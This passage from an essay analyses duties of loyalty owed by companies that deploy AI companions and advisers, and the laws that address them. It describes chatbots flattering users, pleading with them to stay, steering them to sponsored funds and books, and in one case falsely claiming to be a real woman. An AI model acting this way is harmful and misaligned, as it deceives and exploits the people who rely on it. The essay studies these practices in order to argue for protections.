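Suppose a company tests two ways for its AI companion to say goodnight. It adopts the version that gets more users to renew their subscriptions, and that version also happens to leave them less lonely. Nobody is worse off, but Lange would still find a breach of loyalty. He compares the company to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong lies in the basis of her decision. The beneficiary is entitled to judgement she can depend on, and the trustee's conflict of interest makes her judgement unreliable even when an investment turns out well.

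O'Neil's account of obligation supports this verdict, as it did for the adviser whose recommended fund happened to do well.

But the company does not breach its duty merely by hoping that users will stay. Lange allows companies to make a profit, and says that loyalty requires only that they not put their commercial interests above the user's. A woman who pays $10 a month knows that the company would like her to continue, and it may keep her by being useful. The breach is better understood as the company basing decisions on its wish to keep her when it should have based them on what was good for her. If the company would have chosen the same goodnight message for her sake alone, the message might still violate a strict fiduciary rule, but the moral wrong seems slight.

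### Replika and the power to rewrite a companion

In February 2023, Luka, the maker of Replika, released an update that removed sexually explicit role-play. Some people who had been talking to their companions for years now described them as "cold" or "a different person". Lange's August paper cites research in which active users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their closest human friend. After the update, the share of posts about mental health in a Replika user community rose about fivefold.

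Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, a paper of March 2026, argues that the commitment, vulnerability and reconciliation expected in personal relationships presuppose three conditions:

- independence: what each party contributes comes from within the relationship, and not from an outsider's specifications
- non-control: no outsider can alter at will how either party responds
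- non-substitutability: no outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues

Human relationships usually meet these conditions even when an outsider has a good deal of power. Parents who hire a nanny can set her hours and ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but they cannot change her temperament. If they dislike it, they have to hire someone else. Luka changed its companions' personalities overnight, and users carried on in what looked like the same relationship. A user could complain to her companion about the change, but the companion had not made the decision and could not answer for it.

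Lange holds that it is pro tanto wrong for a company to cultivate the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping this power, even if the company never uses it badly. He supports this with the example of a financial firm that writes its advisers' scripts and follow-up routines to make clients feel close to them. If a client comes to rely on her adviser as a result, the firm has obligations to her, because it designed the routines, knew what they would do and profited from them. Whether the adviser also has obligations is a separate question. Similarly, a company could owe something to a user who has only ever dealt with its chatbot, and it would not escape its obligations just because future AI systems could make commitments of their own.

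Lange also argues that something is wrong even if the firm pays compensation and gives notice of every change, because it still encourages deep personal reliance while staying free to reassign the adviser. This is less convincing, since clients know that staff leave, and a firm that reminds them of this has not obviously wronged them. The objection has more force against an app whose companion tells a lonely user that it will never leave her. Lange's own remedies fit this narrower complaint. Lange says companies should not let a companion express commitments they will not honor, and should give notice of changes to its personality and let users take their conversation history elsewhere.

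The Replika update was not manipulation in itself. If Luka wronged its users, it did so by failing those who had come to depend on their companions, not by using their dependence to get something from them. A company would abuse a user's trust if it threatened to make her companion colder unless she bought a more expensive subscription. Companies can have good reasons to change a companion. Lange's August paper permits changes made to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect minors, provided that the company discloses them and gives its real reason.

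His March paper also raises a problem for the idea that a user trusts the company through the system. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano supplies the words with which Christian woos Roxane. Lange argues that even if Roxane knew this, she would still be addressing her replies to Christian. Likewise, a user addresses and trusts her AI companion, and may never think about the company that wrote its personality. Her trust would then be in the companion, which cannot betray her, rather than in the company, which could.

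Baier partly answers this by allowing that people can trust someone without realising it. A woman who tells her AI companion about an affair depends on the company that runs it not to sell the information, and would probably feel let down if it did. Even if she does not trust the company, it may owe her loyalty, as trustees do to unborn grandchildren. If it does, exploiting her would be disloyal, much as it would be disloyal for a guardian to cheat someone who did not know the guardian existed.

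### How the system presents itself, and who answers for it

Before AI chatbots became common, the American law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed that digital platforms should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards their users. Marks says in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026) that the proposal never took hold because platforms lack three features that fiduciary law requires: a defined purpose, meaningful delegation by users, and user vulnerability that arises from trust. He thinks that AI systems sold as advisers, therapists and companions cultivate all three.

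Ian Ayres and Balkin have more recently described AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". They would judge such systems by objective standards, including fiduciary standards where an AI performs a fiduciary's job, so nobody would have to prove that a chatbot meant to mislead a client. Marks agrees, but says they assume that fiduciary treatment applies without explaining when. In his view, that depends on how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. His spectrum runs from systems that companies deliberately market for traditional fiduciary roles to systems that never claimed the authority users attribute to them.

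On this account, a chatbot's words can create a duty that its company never planned. Suppose a company markets its chatbot only as a writing aid, but the chatbot tells a client to leave decisions about her savings to it and promises to say when she should move them. If she relies on it, the company may have taken on some of an adviser's duties, much as a person can become a fiduciary without meaning to. Marks limits those duties to what the system in effect undertook. The company would owe her loyalty, care and confidentiality about her savings, but it would not take on the duties of a lawyer or doctor.

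Marks places responsibility on the deployer, the company that offers the system to users. Lange divides it according to what each company controls. The difference matters if a small firm builds a wellness companion on a larger company's language model, and the companion flatters users because of how the larger company trained the model. Marks would hold the small firm responsible. Lange would hold the larger company to a duty of loyalty in how it trains the model, and the small firm to duties over what it controls, such as the companion's personality.

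Lange's division seems fairer, since the small firm cannot retrain the model, but it may leave the user unable to tell who wronged her. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that divided control blurs who is accountable. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that the user has no contract with most of the companies involved, and that fiduciary duties presuppose a kind of judgement and self-protective motives that AI lacks. This last point counts against making the chatbot a fiduciary, but not against making a company one. Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, thinks that nothing should run a business unless it can be subject to duty and accountability. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot cannot owe loyalty, its power over a user's savings should be the responsibility of someone who can. Marks's rule at least gives the user a company she can identify, and that company can bargain with its suppliers.

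Erickson bases the duties on humanlike design. He expects critics to say that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and tools don't owe anyone loyalty. He replies that a chatbot guides people in many parts of their lives and simulates the role of an adviser, and that the duties would in any case fall on the companies that design and deploy it. Under what he calls fiduciary design, a system would disclose conflicts of interest and refuse to advise if a conflict was serious enough. For example, if someone asked Grok about Elon Musk, it could remind them who owns it.

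A humanlike manner is useful evidence of a duty, but it does not seem essential. A plain web form that asks for a client's income and tells her which fund suits her invites as much reliance as a chatty one, while a cartoon parrot in a language course invites very little. Marks's broader test handles these cases better. Depending on disclosure, as Erickson does, is also risky, because a warning and a "Sponsored" label did little to protect people choosing books with a chatbot's help. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy AI agents for consumers, especially in areas such as finance and health care. This approach emphasizes what the user could lose more than how human the system seems.

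### Shareholders, enforcement and stronger rules

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised Balkin's proposal in 2019, and their objections also apply to AI. One is that a company cannot be loyal to its users if its directors owe duties to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users.

Having shareholders does not by itself exempt a company from these duties. A bank owned by shareholders can act as a trustee, and its directors may not take money from the trust to raise the dividend. The objection is stronger when it concerns how the company makes its money. The bank earns a fee for looking after the trust, whereas a companion app funded by advertising earns more when lonely people stay up talking to it. Lange's rules would require such a company to change its business if it could not neutralise the conflict of interest. Courts might be reluctant to order such a drastic change.

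Enforcement is difficult too. If a company uses flattery to obtain one extra $10 payment from each of a million users, it gains $10 million, but no user has enough at stake to sue. Enforcing Lange's duties would also require inspecting training decisions that users cannot see. He proposes outside reviewers with access to the company's data and permission to publish what they find, but a company has little reason to give them that access unless the law requires it.

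Khan and Pozen also worry that the fiduciary label could displace stronger measures. A company might accept a vague duty of loyalty, hoping to avoid, say, a ban on advertising in companion apps. Lange presents his duties as adding to regulation and competition policy, and applies them only to extended relationships, not every platform. He admits that companies could adopt his review procedures, claim to have complied and leave the conflict of interest in place. Marks's reply to the failure of Balkin's proposal does not remove these worries, because even if an AI adviser may have a clearer purpose than a social network, its company can still make money by defeating that purpose.

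### Trust that users should not have given

Lange argues that the design of an AI leads users to expect loyalty from it. This answers the critic who may say that users know they are talking to an AI and so have only themselves to blame for expecting loyalty. Someone who knows that her companion is software can still come to count on it if it remembers her troubles and asks about them every evening, and the company designed it so that this knowledge would not govern how she responds.

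This reply works well for companion apps, but less well for general-purpose systems. Few users would take an acknowledgement in an essay as Claude's confession of love, as the woman did. Lange answers that if a company can foresee that some people will use its system for companionship, it should either design the system to discourage them or accept some obligations towards them, even if it did not build the system for that purpose. He thinks the moral reason is weaker in this case, however.

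But even if the woman was unreasonable to believe that Claude loved her, its maker would wrong her by using that belief to sell her something, because the duty not to exploit reliance protects gullible people too.

### Paternalism and surveillance

A duty to watch for harm requires a company to monitor its users. Lange concedes that a duty to know what users cannot see about themselves gives the company more power over them. To detect a user's growing isolation, a companion app would have to analyse her most private conversations, and the company could use the same analysis to work out when she would be most likely to buy an upgrade.

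Lange allows companies to limit monitoring for the sake of privacy, but not to use privacy as an excuse for avoiding what they ought to know. Outsiders may be unable to tell which a company is doing. If it encrypts conversations so that it cannot read them, it may be protecting its users or protecting itself from evidence. Lange wants companies to document their reasons so that others can review them, but a company that expects to be reviewed will usually cite privacy, whatever its actual reason.

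Care can also turn into paternalism. Erickson considers a user who asks about the best vape. He thinks a fiduciary system could warn her of the risks but still give her the information, because a fiduciary is an adviser and not a moral authority. How far a system should resist a user would depend partly on how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it affects anyone else.

Baier's example of a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple shows the problem with acting beyond what one has been trusted to do. A woman who asks an assistant to help with her budget has trusted its company with her budget, not with her drinking or her marriage. The assistant can reasonably mention that she spends $300 a month on wine, since that is part of the budget, but it would overstep if it began steering her away from friends who drink. Companies could reduce the conflict between care and good faith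 by asking users early on what they want the system to raise with them, and letting them change their minds. This would not work for someone who has already lost touch with reality, so companies would still need some power to intervene in emergencies.

### A companion, an assistant and a search tool

Suppose the company behind the more expensive fund pays three AI companies to recommend it, and their systems do so without mentioning the payment.

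One company advertises its companion app as a loyal friend. A widow talks to the companion every night for a year and tells it she is terrified of poverty. The companion then reminds her of that fear and suggests the fund. Lange, Marks and Erickson would all find a breach of duty here. The company could object that it offered friendship and never undertook to give financial advice, and Marks does limit a system's duties to what the system undertook. But he also says that loyalty forbids exploiting emotional reliance. The company abuses her trust much as the adviser abused his client's when he used it to obtain a loan for his son.

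Another company sells a general-purpose assistant. The client has used it for eight months, mostly for letters and recipes, but she has also given it her bank statements and asked it to help her plan for retirement. Lange says that an assistant used for months, customised and entrusted with personal information ordinarily meets all his criteria. Marks would want to know how the company marketed the assistant and what the assistant told the client. If it said it had studied her finances and this fund suited her best, she could reasonably think it was advising her in her interest. If the company had carried clearly marked advertisements from the start, she would have less reason to expect it to put its own interests aside, though still no reason to expect a hidden payment. The case for loyalty is therefore strongest for her retirement plan, where she asked for advice, and weaker for recipes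 that include a sponsor's ingredients.

The third company runs a search tool. The client types in a question about safe funds, reads the answer and never returns. Lange thinks a tool for a single session does not solicit reliance in the way a companion does, and Marks would find little delegation unless the tool claimed to be advising her personally. Much like the stranger, the company must not lie to or mislead her, but it has not undertaken to look after her savings.

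Yet much of the experimental evidence that chatbots can manipulate people comes from encounters of roughly this kind. For example, chatbots steered people towards sponsored books without months of prior contact. Companies can therefore manipulate people without becoming their fiduciaries, and rules that protect users only from disloyal advisers would not protect these people.

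## What the law requires of AI advisers and companions

Most of the new American chatbot laws require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, and to respond when someone mentions suicide. Rules against manipulation are rarer, and tend to protect only children or to apply only when the harm is serious. So far, a duty of loyalty for AI systems seems to exist only in unpassed bills and in the older law of professions such as investment advice.

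### Telling users that it is a machine

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), a company must tell each user at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, that she is not communicating with a human. If she keeps talking, it must repeat this at least every three hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

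The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires less of companies when their users are adults. A company has to disclose that its companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. Someone who has downloaded an app that advertises AI companions would probably not be misled, so the company may not have to notify her. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell him that the companion is artificial and remind him every three hours to take a break. Californians injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

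Several states have since copied California, according to *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), an August report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission. In late August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 chatbot laws in 15 states, while Congress had passed none. A White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but makes an exception for child safety, and JCOTS says this is why several states focused on minors.

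### Limits on manipulation

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of SB 243 that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", but the final law has no such rule.

Some states now restrict chatbots that urge users to stay or pretend to be lonely, but JCOTS describes limits on manipulative design mainly as extra protection for minors. Oregon, for example, requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating emotional dependence on a user the company knows or has reason to believe is a minor. The law lists simulated dependence among the statements that could make a reasonable person think she was talking to a human. That seems to misdescribe the problem, because a person can feel guilty about leaving a companion she knows is software.

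Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, also protects adults. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm to her or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. A second ban, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

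A chatbot that tricked the client into the more expensive fund could well meet the harm threshold, since it would cost her $89,000. A companion app that used flattery to get one extra $10 payment from each of a million users probably would not. Like the harm view of betrayal, Article 5 treats a trusted adviser and a stranger alike unless the adviser does more damage.

China regulates attachment more directly. Its interim measures on humanlike AI, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services offered to the Chinese public that simulate a person's personality and ways of thinking (Just Security, 2026). Platforms must detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis and limit excessive use, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). Article 19 requires them to give users a convenient way to exit (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services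 of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A more specific draft from December 2025 would have barred companionship services from obstructing users who wanted to leave, and required providers to assess each user's emotions and level of dependence (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (辛, 2026) compares that draft with the New York and California laws and argues that the American laws let adults decide how close to get to an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable. This describes the two American statutes well. But assessing each user's dependence raises the same privacy problem as Lange's duty to watch for harm.

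### Bills that would require loyalty

North Carolina legislators have proposed a duty of loyalty more than once. Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) describes a bill that combines this duty with a licence for chatbots that deal substantially with health information. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026), sent to a committee in May, also combines the two. It would forbid companies to design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests, meaning the interests affected when users entrust a company with data, labour or attention. The bill therefore treats users' attention much as Baier treats any valued thing that one person leaves in another's care.

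The bill calls users "trusting parties", but a person becomes one just by giving a company personal information, even involuntarily. Someone who asks a search chatbot one question about her savings could therefore be owed loyalty as much as a widow who talks to a companion every night. This definition avoids disputes over whether a user really trusted the company. But scholars such as Lange and Marks limit the duty of loyalty to companies that invited reliance, and the bill abandons that limit. ITIF's *AI companions risk over regulation with state legislation* (2025) uses North Carolina's earlier bill as an example of sweeping and restrictive regulation.

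The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), which legislators sent for study instead of passing, uses "duty of loyalty" more narrowly than fiduciary law does. The bill would require companies to look for emotional dependence in any user and take reasonable steps to reduce it. But its rule against designing a chatbot to favour the company's interests over the user's, which is the core of fiduciary loyalty, would protect only minors.

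### Advisers and therapists

In the United States, investment advisers that manage portfolios by algorithm owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission took this position in 2017 guidance on "robo-advisers". If the client's adviser had used a program to move her into the more expensive fund for a commission, he would still have needed her informed consent. In 2023 the Commission proposed a stricter rule that would have required firms using predictive software to guide investors to eliminate certain conflicts of interest or neutralise their effects. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so firms can still deal with many conflicts through disclosure and consent.

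It is less clear whether the US Investment Advisers Act covers a general-purpose chatbot. In *Lowe v SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a newsletter giving all its readers the same investment advice fell outside the Act. A chatbot that has read a client's bank statements gives more personal advice, but its maker could argue that it sells an assistant and is not in the business of advising on investments.

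States have been quicker to restrict AI therapy. A 2025 Illinois law forbids AI to conduct therapy or make therapeutic decisions on its own, but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative work. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires oversight by licensed professionals and regular testing, according to ITIF. The law also restricts advertising inside conversations and sharing chat logs for advertising, according to Gluck and Fryc. These limits could help a widow who tells a mental health chatbot that she fears poverty, but may not help if she tells a companion chatbot sold as a friend.

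### Investigations and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companions for safety, limit harm to children and teenagers, and inform users and parents about the risks. Almost a year later, JCOTS listed the inquiry but reported no outcome.

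Several states have sued AI companies over claims of expertise. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that its promotion of ChatGPT leads average consumers to believe the chatbot has clinical expertise. Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI in May over a chatbot called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Neither state has to show that the company it sued was a fiduciary. If the allegations are true, though, both companies invited people to rely on their chatbots as they would on a doctor.

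In the best-known private lawsuit, a Florida mother sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. The companies settled in January 2026 (Browning, 2026, *Stealing Hearts, and Data*), so the case will not establish what a company owes to someone who has come to depend on its chatbot. Browning also reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025 after finding, among other things, that Luka had not clearly told users what personal data it collected or why. People confide in companion chatbots, so this finding comes close to a complaint about abused confidences, although the authority decided it under privacy law.

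### A companion that pleads with an adult

Suppose a woman of 40 tells her AI companion she is going to bed. It replies that it will be lonely without her and begs her to stay. She knows it is software, but she stays a little longer.

| Rule | Does the plea break it? |
|---|---|
| New York's companion law | No, if the app gave its notices |
| California's SB 243 | No |
| Oregon's rule on simulated dependence | No, because she is an adult |
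| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not, unless significant harm is likely |
| China's interim measures | Unclear |
| Virginia's SB 796 (not enacted) | Probably not, unless she is becoming dependent |
| North Carolina's SB 963 (not enacted) | Probably |

The plea may well count as a manipulative technique under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, but the harm is small. Even if the most effective tactic in the farewell experiment worked on her every night, she would lose only about eight hours a year. The Act's preamble counts harm that builds up over time, so she would have a better case if the companion's pleas had kept her up until three every morning and she had lost her job. She would still have to show that the pleas, and not her own loneliness, were to blame.

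In China, the company may comply with Article 19 if she can close the conversation with one tap, since a plea to stay does not obviously make leaving inconvenient. But if she is already dependent on the companion, the company will find it hard to claim that it is limiting excessive use while it lets the companion plead with her to stay every night.

The duty of loyalty in Virginia's bill covers only chatbots that have at least a million monthly users and that minors are reasonably likely to use. Another part of the bill requires companion apps to keep minors out. An app that did so effectively could argue that it owed its adult users no duty of loyalty.

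The North Carolina bill would protect her best. It requires companies that offer companionship to put a user's psychological well-being ahead of their interest in "engagement or retention" when they guard against emotional dependence. A separate rule forbids designs that influence users towards results against their best interests, even if the harm is not significant. She would have to show only that staying up was bad for her and that the company had designed the companion to keep her up, not that anyone had deceived her. The duty is still weaker than the one Lange proposes, because the rule on influence would apparently allow a goodnight message that a company chose to win renewals, as long as it happened to benefit users.

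The "friction-free exit" that JCOTS recommends for all users could deal with the plea. It would ban manipulative features that make it harder to leave a chat than to stay. Companies would find this rule easier to follow than a duty to serve each user's best interests. But it would not protect the widow whose companion uses her fear of poverty to sell her a fund, because she isn't trying to leave. Legislators cannot list every such tactic in advance. American companies may also argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech. JCOTS reports that this is still in dispute, and that users may have a right to receive what chatbots produce.

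### Whether a reminder removes the trust

New York's reminders are meant to limit users' attachment to AI. The lawmaker Alex Bores, quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), says that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached.

The evidence gives this theory limited support. In the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who knew their advice came from an AI trusted its source less, but flattery swayed them about as much as it swayed others. Replika's users grieved when their companions changed, although most of them presumably knew the companions were software. Neither finding comes from a test of reminders during a long conversation, so New York's rule may do some good. But someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night will see only the first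 notice each time.

Disclosure matters more to people who actually believe a chatbot is human. Browning describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef with cognitive problems after a stroke. Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie" repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to meet her and died three days later. Even if he had seen a notice at the start of the chat, what the chatbot told him afterwards could have undermined it. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human, such as the one in Virginia's bill, would have addressed the problem more directly.

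These notices are inadequate for most users because they describe the chatbot but not the company behind it. North Carolina's bill would require a notice at the start of every interaction that the chatbot cannot feel love and has no preferences, and users would then have to click a button such as "I understand." The woman in the example would learn that her companion will not miss her, but the notice need not tell her that the company benefits when she stays up. Even if it did, the experiments on human advisers who disclosed their conflicts of interest suggest that she might stay anyway.
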